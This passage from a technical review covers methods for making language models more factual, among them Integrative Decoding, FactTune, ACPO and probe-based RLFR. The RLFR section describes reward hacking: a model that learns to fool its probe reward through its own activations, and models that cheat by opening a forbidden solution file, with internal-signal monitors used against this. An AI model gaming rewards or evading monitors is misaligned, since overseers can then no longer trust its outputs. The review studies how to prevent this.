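On LongFact, recall rose more than precision. Gemma 2's answers went from about 75 correct facts to about 89. The rival methods that write a new answer often gained precision by leaving facts out, as these results for Llama 3 show:

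| Method | Precision | Recall | F1@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 90.0 | 70.7 | 78.8 |
| USC | 89.7 | 71.8 | 79.3 |
| Self-reflection | 89.4 | 46.1 | 58.6 |
| FSC | 92.5 | 47.3 | 60.2 |
| Self-endorsement, selecting an answer | 92.5 | 68.0 | 77.7 |
| Self-endorsement, writing a new answer | 91.8 | 47.7 | 62.0 |
| ID | 92.2 | 77.7 | 83.6 |

FSC had slightly higher precision than ID, but its answers contained about 61 correct facts, compared with 90 for greedy decoding and 99 for ID. FSC summarizes what several answers share, so its output is shorter than any of them. ID writes a full answer from the beginning, so its answers don't tend to be shorter.

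However, the LongFact prompt for ID includes an instruction to "try to add more details" to the earlier answer, which the other methods did not receive. This instruction may explain part of the higher recall. Running greedy decoding on a single copy with the same instruction would measure its effect. The judge is also weaker on LongFact than in the other tests, because GPT-4 decided whether each fact was true without any reference text and could accept false claims that match its own errors.

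In a smaller check, three students rated Llama 3's answers to 128 TruthfulQA questions under each of six methods. They marked 65.6% of ID's answers as true, compared with 64.1% for self-reflection and 59.4% for USC. ID's lead over self-reflection is only two answers, too few to establish which method is better.

### More samples, larger models and the cost

ID's accuracy on biographies generally kept rising as Cheng and colleagues increased the number of samples from four to 16, though each extra sample added less than the one before. Adding copies doesn't change the prompt in each copy, so this improvement is good evidence that combining the samples helps.

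USC and self-reflection did not improve reliably with more samples, and on weaker models they sometimes got worse. Cheng and colleagues found that USC tended to pick whichever answer came first in the prompt. This bias seems to depend on the model. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the answers five times for PaLM 2-L, USC averaged 68.3% truthfulness, while always picking the first answer would have scored about 63%, the same as picking at random. But even PaLM 2-L did worse on GSM8K with 16 samples than with eight, probably because long prompts made it harder to count the answers. ID avoids such prompts because each copy of the prompt contains only one earlier answer.

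Larger models usually gained more. On biographies, ID added about one point to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 2.5 points to the 13-billion version and 12.1 points to the 70-billion version. For Qwen2.5, the gain was 3.3 points at 3 billion parameters and between 7.3 and 10.5 points at the four larger sizes. This is probably because voting can only bring out facts that the samples or the model's predictions already favour. Llama 2 got about one achievement in six right, so there was often no correct answer to vote for.

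With four samples and 64 questions processed together, ID took 11 times as long per token as greedy decoding. USC took nine times as long, self-reflection and FSC 19 times, and self-endorsement 71 to 82 times. Chang and colleagues measured a factor of 9.2 for ID with eight samples and one question at a time, when the hardware has more spare capacity. Much of the extra time is unavoidable, because with four samples ID has to generate eight texts for every answer, the four samples and then four copies. Cheng and colleagues suggest using the vote only at difficult tokens, but they did not test this.

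### A less favourable retest

Chang and colleagues compared their own decoder, Monitoring Decoding, with other methods, including ID. The table shows the scores they reported for greedy decoding and ID. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a response counts as correct if it contains one of the listed answers.

| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 37.9 → 38.0 | 64.8 → 59.3 | 36.6 → 33.1 | 24.2 → 10.9 |
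| Llama-3-8B | 42.4 → 40.9 | 72.4 → 77.0 | 39.6 → 38.5 | 81.4 → 73.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 43.6 → 36.5 | 54.0 → 41.7 | 23.0 → 19.0 | 60.9 → 48.3 |

ID improved only two of the 12 scores, one of them by 0.1 points. It lowered scores on GSM8K, where two correct solutions may take their steps in a different order and a vote on each token can mix them into a calculation that follows neither. Majority voting avoids this because it compares only the final answers.

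The TruthfulQA results are harder to reconcile. With the same Llama 3 model, Cheng and colleagues found that ID gained 11.2 points, while Chang and colleagues found that it lost 1.5. Their scores for greedy decoding also differ by nine points, so the prompts, the judge or the choice of questions must have affected the results. Chang and colleagues describe ID as sensitive to the sampling temperature, but Cheng and colleagues found gains on biographies at every temperature they tried, from 0.3 to 0.7. Each group had a reason to tune its own method more carefully, and neither result settles whether ID helps on TruthfulQA. Chang and colleagues did not test biographies or LongFact, so their results do not challenge ID's gains on longer texts.

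### When most samples share an error

Voting strengthens whatever the model says most often. If 30% of samples give the right answer and 60% give the same wrong answer, a vote over 64 samples is right less than 1% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that, for small models, voting lowers expected accuracy on most hard science questions. Choosing among whole answers has the same weakness. Wang, Li and colleagues found that when only one of five sampled programs was correct, USC chose it 13.9% of the time, compared with 20% for picking at random.

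The same thing happened in ID when Cheng and colleagues asked for five achievements of the computer scientist Carroll Morgan. Nine of the 16 samples falsely credited him with work on the programming language ALGOL, and the final answer repeated the claim. That answer also falsely credited him with developing another language, PL/I, which appeared in only three samples. It left out his work on program verification, although at least seven samples mentioned it and the judge accepted that claim when other methods made it.

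The reason is probably that ID votes on the next word, not on complete claims. Once the text reads "a key figure in the development of the programming language", the only choice left is which language to name. Copies whose samples never mentioned PL/I still assign it a probability, based on what the model would say regardless of the sample. Greedy decoding also named PL/I, so the model evidently tended to make this false claim even without ID.

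Disagreement among the samples can also make the text vaguer. Asked about David Waltz, another computer scientist, the model credited him with a different set of inventions in almost every sample. Four of the five lines in ID's answer were correct, while greedy decoding had none correct. But the correct lines were general statements such as "He has authored numerous influential research papers", which would fit almost any well-known scientist. The one line that named a specific algorithm was wrong. General statements conflict with few samples, so they do well in the vote, and the accuracy score gives them as much credit as specific ones. Vagueness does not explain all of ID's gains, though. For the software engineer David Parnas, ID gave five correct achievements, including the specific principle of information hiding, while greedy decoding gave two.

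In three of the 16 samples about Waltz, the model wrote that it knew of no prominent person by that name. ID still produced five achievements, because it has no rule for stopping when the samples conflict. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues, 2025) adds such a rule. Its method, ConGrs, lines up five answers word by word, and a second language model groups the differing passages by meaning. ConGrs keeps passages that appear in at least a chosen share of the answers, such as half. The second model then repairs the grammar, or abstains if only fragments remain.

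On biographies by Qwen2.5-72B, the sampled answers had an average FActScore of 0.68, but those that led ConGrs to abstain averaged only 0.31. ConGrs therefore abstained mostly where the model knew little. On questions with false premises, keeping only passages found in at least half of the answers cut the share of questions the model tried to answer from 25% to 11%. Users can set this threshold to favor either more facts or fewer mistakes, an option ID does not offer.

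No threshold removes an error that every sample repeats. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 samples all mean the same as the model's wrong greedy answer. In that case, every copy in ID contains the same false claim, and ConGrs treats the claim as fully agreed upon. Reasoning before answering may make this more common, since Althoubi found that two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when a model's reasoning mode was on.

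## Fine-tuning on how often sampled answers agree: FactTune and ACPO

Integrative Decoding has to generate and compare several samples for every request, but training can do this work once, in advance. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, introduced an early example called FactTune. A model writes several biographies of the same person, a program estimates how reliable each one is, and DPO trains the model to prefer the more reliable ones. The trained model then generates text normally, with no loss of speed.

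Tian and colleagues use the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born to explain why pretraining leaves room for improvement. A model that almost always answers "idk, probably Paris?" is right, but pretraining penalises it heavily if the training text words the answer differently. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many cities, including wrong ones, gets a lower loss. Pretraining can therefore leave probability on false answers even when the model has learned a good deal about the true one.

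### How FactTune scores a biography

In the paper's example, a model writes that Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951 in Paris and is a renowned flutist. GPT-3.5 splits the text into atomic claims and turns each claim into a question, such as "In what year was Yo-Yo Ma born?" A vague question like "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could itself cause disagreement, since the model could answer "basketball" as well as "cello", so GPT-3.5 should ask which instrument he plays.

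Llama-1-7B then answers each question 20 times, and a program groups the matching answers. The confidence for a claim is the share of answers in the largest group. If $n_{i,g}$ is the number of answers to question $i$ that fall in group $g$, a biography $y$ with $m$ claims scores

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_g \frac{n_{i,g}}{20}$$

Suppose 9 of the 20 answers give 1955 as the year of birth, 18 give Paris as the place, and all 20 give the cello as the instrument. The three claims then score 0.45, 0.90 and 1.00, for an average of 0.78.

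But Ma was born in 1955 and plays the cello, so two of the three claims in this biography are false, and the one about the flute has a perfect score. The formula never compares the sampled answers with the claim, so a biography with the right year and instrument would also score 0.78. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism. FactTune's score measures how consistently the model answers questions about the topics in a text, so it favours a biography that mentions the instrument over one that mentions the year. This helps only because models usually write correctly about what they know well.

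*Self-Alignment for Factuality* (2024) uses self-evaluation, in which the model judges whether each claim is true, and trains the model to judge more accurately. On biographies, this gave higher FActScores than the paper's own reproduction of FactTune. Checking the claim itself may partly explain the improvement. The reproduced FactTune scores differed from the original ones, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

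### From scores to preference pairs

For each of 296 people in the training set, Llama-1-7B wrote ten short biographies at temperature 1. Any two biographies of the same person with different scores form a preference pair, which gives up to 45 pairs per person and 13,320 in total. The medical set covers 150 conditions, with six questions about each condition and six answers to each question, which gives up to 13,500 pairs. Tian and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the sampled texts and then applied DPO to the pairs.

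The researchers call this version FactTune-MC, for "model confidence", and it needs no reference text. FactTune-FS uses the same procedure but scores each text with FActScore, so it needs Wikipedia during training but not afterwards. The researchers drew the confidence samples from Llama-1-7B even when they trained Llama 2, so in those experiments the signal came from an older model's knowledge.

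### Fewer errors, and often fewer facts

The table shows correct and wrong claims per response, with precision in brackets. The baseline is the model after fine-tuning on the sampled texts but before DPO.

| Model and task | Baseline | FactTune-MC | FactTune-FS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, biographies | 13.78 / 12.16 (0.568) | 10.59 / 2.94 (0.783) | 14.81 / 3.75 (0.812) |
| Llama 1, medical questions | 10.75 / 6.31 (0.630) | 12.31 / 6.88 (0.642) | 10.88 / 4.50 (0.707) |
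| Llama 2, biographies | 12.19 / 5.19 (0.701) | 11.31 / 2.06 (0.846) | 17.06 / 2.00 (0.895) |
| Llama 2, medical questions | 11.75 / 6.75 (0.635) | 11.41 / 4.80 (0.704) | 12.53 / 3.47 (0.783) |

On Llama 1 biographies, FactTune-MC removed about three quarters of the wrong claims and nearly a quarter of the correct ones. On medical questions, Llama 1 made slightly more wrong claims after this tuning but also more correct ones, so precision rose by only about one point. FactTune-FS increased the correct claims and reduced the wrong ones in all four tests. ITI, whose probes were trained on FActScore labels, also beat FactTune-MC on Llama 2 medical questions.

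The paper's abstract reports a 58% lower error rate on biographies and a 40% lower rate on medical questions. Both figures compare FactTune-FS on Llama 2 with Llama-2-Chat. On biographies, 25.2% of Llama-2-Chat's claims were wrong, compared with 10.5% for FactTune-FS and 15.4% for FactTune-MC. FactTune-MC therefore lowered the error rate on biographies by about 39%, and it lowered the rate on medical questions by about 19%. It also gave fewer correct claims per biography than Llama-2-Chat, 11.31 compared with 19.03.

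Applying FactTune-MC to Llama-2-Chat itself avoided this loss of detail. Correct claims per biography rose from 19.03 to 20.91, and wrong ones fell from 6.41 to 4.84. On medical questions, precision rose only slightly, from 0.636 to 0.645.

FActScore is both the training target and the main measure for FactTune-FS, so Tian and colleagues asked people to check some of the model's texts. For Llama 1, the human raters put precision on biographies at 0.582 before DPO and 0.846 after, while FActScore gave 0.669 and 0.921. On medical questions, the human figures were 0.662 and 0.838. The improvement is therefore real, even though FActScore's ratings of the biographies were too high. Nobody checked FactTune-MC this way. It was never trained on FActScore, so it had less opportunity to exploit FActScore's mistakes, but its results still depend on one automatic checker.

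The writing also became plainer. GPT-4 rated FactTune-FS as less conversational than the baseline in 31 of 40 comparisons for Llama 1. FactTune-MC still made factual errors in a sample biography of the film-maker Greta Gerwig. It dated *Lady Bird* to 2012, five years too early, and wrongly said she played the title role in a film about Jackie Kennedy.

### Which parts of the scoring matter

Tian and colleagues tried several ways of computing the confidence score, with 12 samples instead of 20. In the cheapest version, a program picks out names and other entities in the text, and the model regenerates each one several times. This version doesn't need GPT-3.5 to extract claims and write questions. The table gives the precision after training.

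| Unit | Matching of answers | Confidence measure | Biographies | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Shared words | Entropy | 0.693 | 0.660 |
| Entity | Shared words | Largest group | 0.693 | 0.673 |
| Claim | Shared words | Entropy | 0.810 | 0.711 |
| Claim | Shared words | Largest group | 0.840 | 0.673 |
| Claim | GPT-3.5 | Entropy | 0.778 | 0.661 |
| Claim | GPT-3.5 | Largest group | 0.794 | 0.668 |

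Extracting whole claims improved biographies by more than ten points but made little difference on most of the medical tests. Neither confidence measure was consistently better. Comparing the words in two answers, ignoring common ones such as "the", worked better than asking GPT-3.5 whether the answers meant the same thing. The researchers suspect that word matching makes errors in a consistent direction, which mostly preserves the ranking of biographies, while GPT-3.5's errors go in both directions and add noise.

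### Why more accurate texts can teach a model to invent

FactTune trains a model on text that a language model wrote from memory. Training on more accurate text from elsewhere might seem better. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tested this on Llama-2-7B with 500 training biographies and the 183 people from the FActScore study. They had the base model write one set of biographies from memory and another with passages from a search system in its prompt. They then used these texts in several ways:

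| Training | FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, writing from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| None, writing with retrieved passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuning on biographies from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuning on biographies with retrieval | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on biographies from memory, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring retrieval over memory | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

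The biographies written with retrieval were much more accurate, but fine-tuning on them made the model less factual than fine-tuning on its own biographies did. Using them as the preferred texts in DPO was far worse, producing a model that made about 60% more wrong claims than the untrained one. DPO raised the score when the preferred texts were the better of the model's own biographies.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the retrieved passages contained facts the model had never learned. If the training text gives an obscure actor's birthplace, for example, the model may not retain it but can still learn that a biography should name a birthplace. It will then invent one for the next obscure actor.

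Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, found a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model a reference document when it wrote the preferred answers but not when it wrote the rejected ones. Training on these pairs lowered the share of correct sentences on the test questions from 49.2% to 39.4%, as correct sentences rose from 461 to 877 and wrong ones from 476 to 1,347. The model had learned to write more but lacked the knowledge to do so accurately. Gu and colleagues suggest another possible cause. The two answers in each pair came from different prompts, so DPO could lower its loss by imitating the style of document-based answers, whether or not their content was true. Neither experiment separates this effect from that of training on unfamiliar facts, and both may contribute.

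The same problem affects the ordinary training of chat models. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-70B on answers written by people, its FActScore on biographies fell from 53.1 to 44.7. Further DPO for helpfulness lowered it to 42.3, partly because the answers became longer. The full FLAME method uses the model to identify instructions that need factual answers. For those, it replaces the human answers with ones the base model generated without retrieval, then adds preference pairs ranked by a fact-checker that uses retrieval. This raised FActScore to 47.9, and an automatic judge preferred its answers on general instructions 51.2% of the time. DPO for factuality alone reached a FActScore of 47.1, but its win rate was 40.8%.

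### Rewarding a whole answer also rewards its mistakes

Even with a model's own texts, a preferred biography usually contains some false sentences and a rejected one some true sentences. DPO cannot tell them apart. If the preferred answer $y_w$ consists of sentences $s_1, \dots, s_N$, its log-ratio in the DPO loss is a sum over all of them:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\pi(s_i|x,s_{<i})}{\pi_{ref}(s_i|x,s_{<i})}$$

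In ordinary DPO, raising the probability of any sentence in the preferred answer lowers the loss, even if the sentence is false. Mask-DPO uses a separate model to label each sentence as true or false, then leaves false sentences in preferred answers and true sentences in rejected answers out of the loss. On questions about new topics from the same collection as the training data, 77.5% of sentences were correct with Mask-DPO, compared with 68.4% with ordinary DPO.

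The same labelling model built the training pairs and measured these results, which may exaggerate the difference. The mask raised FActScore by only about two points. Gu and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the Wikipedia-scored version of FactTune. On biographies, FActScore rose from 30.3 to 38.0, as wrong claims fell from an average of 31.6 to 24.0 and correct ones from 16.8 to 15.9. The method still works on a newer model, though most of the claims remained wrong. Mask-DPO scored 39.4, but its biographies contained only 12.2 correct claims on average.

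*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses reinforcement learning with a reward of one if a fact-checker with retrieval finds no errors in the whole response, and zero otherwise. On Qwen3 reasoning models, this cut the hallucination rate in open-ended writing by 39.3%, more than rewards that gave partial credit did. The method needs a source of facts, so it builds on FactTune-FS rather than the reference-free version.

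### How ACPO compares sampled answers

FactTune-MC needs GPT-3.5 to extract claims and write questions, followed by 20 more answers to every question. Chen and colleagues estimated that applying it to LongFact, with 30 responses per question, would require two million calls to GPT-3.5. Their alternative, ACPO, compares the sampled responses with each other directly, in the following steps:

1. The model writes 30 responses to a question.
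2. A program splits the responses into sentences and treats each sentence as one fact.
3. A small language model turns every sentence into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups similar sentences.
4. Each sentence earns its response one point if its cluster contains at least two sentences, and loses one point otherwise.
5. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer, which gives one preference pair per question.

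A response with $C$ sentences in shared clusters and $I$ isolated sentences scores $C - I$. Nine shared and three isolated sentences score 6, while five shared sentences and no isolated ones score 5. FactTune's average would favour the shorter response here. Using a sum rewards responses for including more facts, provided that most of them recur.

One of the paper's training examples is about the De Beers diamond monopoly. The rejected response describes a legal challenge from Cut Stone, a South African rival that does not exist. An invented detail like this is unlikely to appear in any of the other 29 responses, so the response loses a point for it. Unlike FactTune, ACPO scores what the response states.

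The comparison is crude, however. A sentence can contain several facts, and two sentences that differ only in a date may be similar enough to land in the same cluster. A false sentence also needs only one match among the 30 responses to earn a point. But in a test on biographies with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, raising the minimum cluster size from two to three lowered FActScore from 51.8 to 50.4 and the number of claims from 67 to 49.

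### ACPO against a supervised method

Chen and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,097 LongFact questions. They tested the models on 233 other LongFact questions and on biographies, which differ from the training questions. The main baseline was FactAlign, which trains on the same questions but uses FActScore to label individual facts as true or false. The table shows the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supports and, in brackets, the number of claims per response.

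| Model and test | Original model | FactAlign | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, LongFact | 79.8 (121) | 83.3 (120) | 82.1 (144) |
| Llama 3, biographies | 55.9 (61) | 57.1 (57) | 58.0 (68) |
| Phi-3, LongFact | 78.0 (90) | 81.2 (114) | 84.6 (71) |
| Phi-3, biographies | 41.7 (88) | 47.1 (101) | 51.8 (67) |

ACPO beat FactAlign in three of the four tests and by 1.95 points on average, without using any outside facts. But the results differed between the two models. On Llama 3, ACPO's precision was 0.15 points lower than FactAlign's on average, but its responses contained roughly 20% more supported claims. On Phi-3, its precision was about four points higher, but it gave roughly 30% fewer supported claims than FactAlign, and fewer than the original model. The better method for Phi-3 therefore depends on how much detail a user wants.

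Part of the lead also comes from the decoding settings. The researchers used greedy decoding for ACPO but sampling for the other models. When every model used greedy decoding, the average lead shrank to 1.2 points.

The difference between the two models probably comes from how often their samples agree. Phi-3 produced three isolated clusters for every shared one, compared with 1.8 for Llama 3. When most sentences lose a point, short responses score best. Phi-3's preferred answers were shorter than its rejected ones, while Llama 3's were longer.

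Brevity alone cannot explain the improvement. When Chen and colleagues trained Phi-3 to prefer its shortest responses, it made only 10.6 claims per biography, but its FActScore was 42.8, almost the same as the original model's 42.9 with greedy decoding. Training it to prefer its longest responses gave 41.3. Removing the penalty for isolated sentences gave a score of 46.9 and nearly 100 claims, so much of the gain in precision came from penalising claims that no other sample repeated.

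ACPO training also worked better than using the same score to choose among samples when generating an answer. On biographies written by Phi-3, picking the highest-scoring sample raised FActScore from 42.9 to 45.7, while training raised it to 51.8 with a single greedy answer. Doing both raised it to 54.0. Once the responses had been sampled, building a preference pair took 3.3 seconds, compared with about 23 minutes when GPT-4 extracted and checked the facts.

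### Agreement after training

FactTune and ACPO are offline methods. They collect responses and scores before DPO begins, so the signal stays fixed while the model changes. But training can change how much the model's later samples agree, and thus how well that agreement indicates whether an answer is correct.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how often ten answers to a TruthfulQA question all fell into one group. In a series of models built on Mistral-7B, this happened on 0.0% of questions for the base model, 1.5% after fine-tuning on example responses and 4.0% after DPO. The effect depends heavily on the model and training method. The rate was 28.5% for the post-trained version of Qwen3-14B and 1.0% for its base version, but only 0.5% for Tulu-3, which was trained with DPO. Semantic entropy can't separate right from wrong answers on questions where all the answers fall into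 one group, but in Liu's main test the entropy of the model's token probabilities did so slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.603).

These models were trained on general preferences rather than agreement. ACPO rewards agreement directly, so one would expect a stronger effect. Phi-3's average ACPO score rose from −5.61 before training to 1.27 after. Part of this rise may come from shorter answers with fewer isolated sentences.

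A second round of training, with new samples from the trained model, gives clearer evidence that agreement can increase without accuracy improving. The average score rose again, to 2.30, but FActScore on biographies fell from 51.8 to 48.2. Claims per biography increased from 67 to 81, which implies about four more correct claims and nine more wrong ones. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted to the LongFact questions, because the first round had already gone through the training pairs 25 times. Repeated rounds may also make the model collapse onto a few answers.

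*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) favours training models for self-consistency but recommends combining it with another objective, such as training on true data or a penalty for departing from a reference model. Otherwise the model can learn a trivial solution, such as answering "Paris" to every question, which would be perfectly self-consistent. DPO already includes such a reference model.

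FactTune takes its confidence samples from a base model, the kind that Nakkiran and colleagues found to be best calibrated. ACPO samples from models that have already had preference training, so agreement among their answers may be a less reliable sign that an answer is correct.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) trains for variety among sampled answers instead of agreement. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave identical answers in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations, so semantic entropy could not detect them. The paper builds preference pairs that favor a varied set of answers over a repetitive one, so that repeated sampling reveals the model's uncertainty. Training for agreement tries to improve the single answer a user sees, while training for variety makes errors easier to detect afterwards.

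### What preference training can and cannot change

Tian and colleagues and Gu and colleagues tested their models on people and topics that did not appear in the training data, so training could not have taught the models facts about them. Training can make a model leave out uncertain details, as the drop in both correct and wrong claims on Llama 1 biographies suggests. In FLAME, the trained model similarly gave less detail about the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew and made fewer errors, but still wrote at length about the well-known actor Ji Sung.

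Training can also bring out facts that the model already holds. FactTune-FS raised the average number of correct claims in Llama 2 biographies from 12.19 to 17.06, which leaving out claims could not do alone. Before DPO, Llama 1 wrote that the businessman Mukesh Ambani was born in Mumbai, while both FactTune versions correctly wrote Aden. The paper shows only one biography from each model, so the change could be chance, but such a correction would be expected if the model already gave Aden some probability.

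Gu and colleagues argue that training alters how knowledge is organised inside the model. They sampled up to 256 answers per question from the original and trained models and kept the most accurate one. If training only made good answers more frequent, the original model should catch up given enough samples. The original model improved from 47.8% to 81.0%, but the trained model improved from 70.7% to 94.1%, so a gap remained.

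This is weak evidence that the model gained new knowledge. The gap shrank from 23 to 13 points, and with long answers even 256 attempts may not produce one that is entirely correct. Also, the score is the share of sentences that are correct, so the trained model could raise it by writing fewer doubtful sentences.

Short questions are a better test, because the model cannot improve its score by changing the subject. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,700 pairs of biographies ranked by FActScore, using five preference methods. Most of the resulting models were more accurate on biographies. But Llama 3 improved only slightly on open-ended questions about other subjects, and got worse on short questions about particular people and things and on questions with false premises. The largest drop was 8.47%.

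Yuan and colleagues compared each model's token choices before and after training and found that they had changed less than a third as often on the open-ended questions as on biographies. Adding preference pairs about single facts improved results by 3.45% on average. For these pairs, the researchers chose facts that the model judged correctly in some samples and wrongly in others, because the model has some knowledge of these facts that training can bring out.

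If a model has never learned a person's birthplace, its sampled answers won't reliably include the right one for fine-tuning to favor. If it has learned the wrong birthplace, all 20 of FactTune's sampled answers may repeat it, and a biography that includes the error will then score higher than one that leaves it out.

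## Rewarding a model by its own internal signals: RLFR

FactTune and ACPO score a text by how well the model's samples agree. A probe can instead score each claim from the model's activations on a single text, without further samples. In February 2026, Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes as the reward in reinforcement learning. They call the method RLFR, for "reinforcement learning from feature rewards", where a feature is a concept that researchers can read from a model's activations.

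### Flagging invented names and dates as the model writes

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had already trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers. They chose these entities because each one corresponds to specific tokens. A probe can score an entity as soon as it appears, whereas a program that extracts whole claims can't run until the sentence ends.

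The training data came from LongFact++, which combines the 2,280 prompts in LongFact with about ten times as many new ones. It covers general topics, famous people, citations and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled each entity in the models' answers as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. Entities with either of the last two labels counted as hallucinated.

These labels contain many mistakes. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. When the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

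The simplest version of the probe computes the probability that token $i$ belongs to an invented entity from its activations $h_i$ in a late layer:

$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b)$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens, because the error may be in only one token, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". A stronger version also uses LoRA, which trains small additions to the model's layers and can slightly change what the model writes. The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B on LongFact, on medical questions absent from training and on TriviaQA.

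| Method | LongFact | Medical questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The probes clearly beat semantic entropy, but they had the advantage of training on labels from the same procedure as the long-form test labels. They also needed long answers in their training data, since probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on LongFact.

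At a threshold that flags 10% of the real entities in LongFact answers, the LoRA probe detects 72% of the invented ones. If an answer contains 100 entities and 20 are invented, the probe would detect about 14 of those and wrongly flag eight real ones. It can also miss false claims about how real entities are related, such as crediting a scientist with a prize that someone else won.

Obeso and colleagues tried stopping the model whenever a token's score crossed a threshold and replacing the answer with "I don't know". On SimpleQA, this made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers. RLFR instead uses the warning to prompt the model to reconsider the claim.

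### How RLFR handles a doubtful claim

Prasad and colleagues applied RLFR to Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open instruction-tuned model from Google. They used about 20,000 LongFact++ prompts for training and 999 others for testing. The procedure has four steps:

1. The first probe predicts whether each token belongs to the same claim as the token before it, which divides the text into claims.
2. The second probe estimates the probability that each claim is false, and flags the claim if the probability is at least 0.7.
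3. In a separate context, the model decides whether to keep, retract or correct the flagged claim, and writes a short passage that does so.
4. A third probe scores corrections and a fourth scores retractions. These scores supply the main part of the reward.

Before training, Gemma was poor at the third step. Given 1.14 million false claims, it kept 39% of them, tried to correct 48% and retracted 13%. Only 15% of its corrections fixed the error, while 69% of its retractions withdrew the right thing. Overall, it successfully corrected or retracted about one false claim in six.

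Because retracting is so much easier than correcting, a model that earned the same reward for both would probably retract everything. The researchers therefore made retractions worth less. If $p_c$ is the estimated probability that a correction succeeds and $p_r$ the same for a retraction, the rewards are

$$r_{\text{correct}} = \mathrm{clip}(p_c), \qquad r_{\text{retract}} = 0.65\,\mathrm{clip}(p_r - \lambda)$$

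where "clip" keeps a value between 0.1 and 0.95. The penalty $\lambda$ rises when retractions make up more than 40% of the model's responses and falls when they make up less. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and a retraction is 90% likely to succeed. It earns 0.52, so a correction pays better if its estimated chance of success is above 52%.

A copy of the original Gemma also checks each response. Unreadable responses get a reward of −0.2, and vague ones get 0. Responses that keep the claim also get 0, even if it is true. A correction that is not specific enough gets at most 0.65. The model writes 32 responses to each flagged claim, and training makes the ones that score above the average of the 32 more likely.

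The results during training show why the penalty was necessary. Of the errors that the probes caught, the model successfully retracted about half and fixed fewer than 3% after 60 updates. After 360 updates, it retracted 36% and fixed 17%. The combined success rate hardly changed, so the later training mostly replaced retractions with more useful corrections.

### Why the reward comes from a frozen copy

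During training, the researchers feed the learning model's text into a frozen copy of the original Gemma, and the third and fourth probes read the activations there. If the probes read the learning model directly, it could come to represent bad corrections the way it used to represent good ones, and get a high reward without writing anything better. With a frozen copy, the same text always produces the same activations, so the learning model can raise its score only by changing the text.

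Ordinary reinforcement learning already makes the first kind of cheating less direct. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden*, a literature review on the forum LessWrong, explains that these algorithms make high-scoring texts more likely but do not calculate how to change the activations for a given text. Training can still shift the activations as a side effect, but the frozen copy keeps these shifts from affecting the reward.

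This design requires a probe that works on text its own model did not write. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes did, with an AUROC on another model's answers that was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUROC on their own model's answers. This suggests that such probes measure something more general than a model's uncertainty about its own answers, such as how plausible a claim is according to the model processing it.

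In a related experiment, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compared signals from a frozen copy of the model with signals from the model's own activations. Models learned to solve arithmetic puzzles while a penalty based on an internal signal discouraged them from opening a forbidden file. The researchers then gave the models chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file. All the models trained with the penalty had almost stopped cheating. Those whose signal came from a frozen copy solved 71% of the puzzles honestly, compared with 48% to 60% for those whose signal came from their own activations.

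### Where the 58% reduction comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that RLFR reduces hallucinations by 58%. This figure describes the trained model working together with the probes. The averages from their three training runs show how it arises:

| Stage | False claims per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, without corrections in its text | 15.8 | 10 points |
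| Trained model, with corrections in its text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After counting the effect of the corrections themselves | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the first 10 points remain when the trained model runs without the probes. They are a side effect, since the reward depended only on how the model responded to flagged claims. Training the model to reconsider its claims when asked apparently also made it somewhat less likely to make false ones in the first place.

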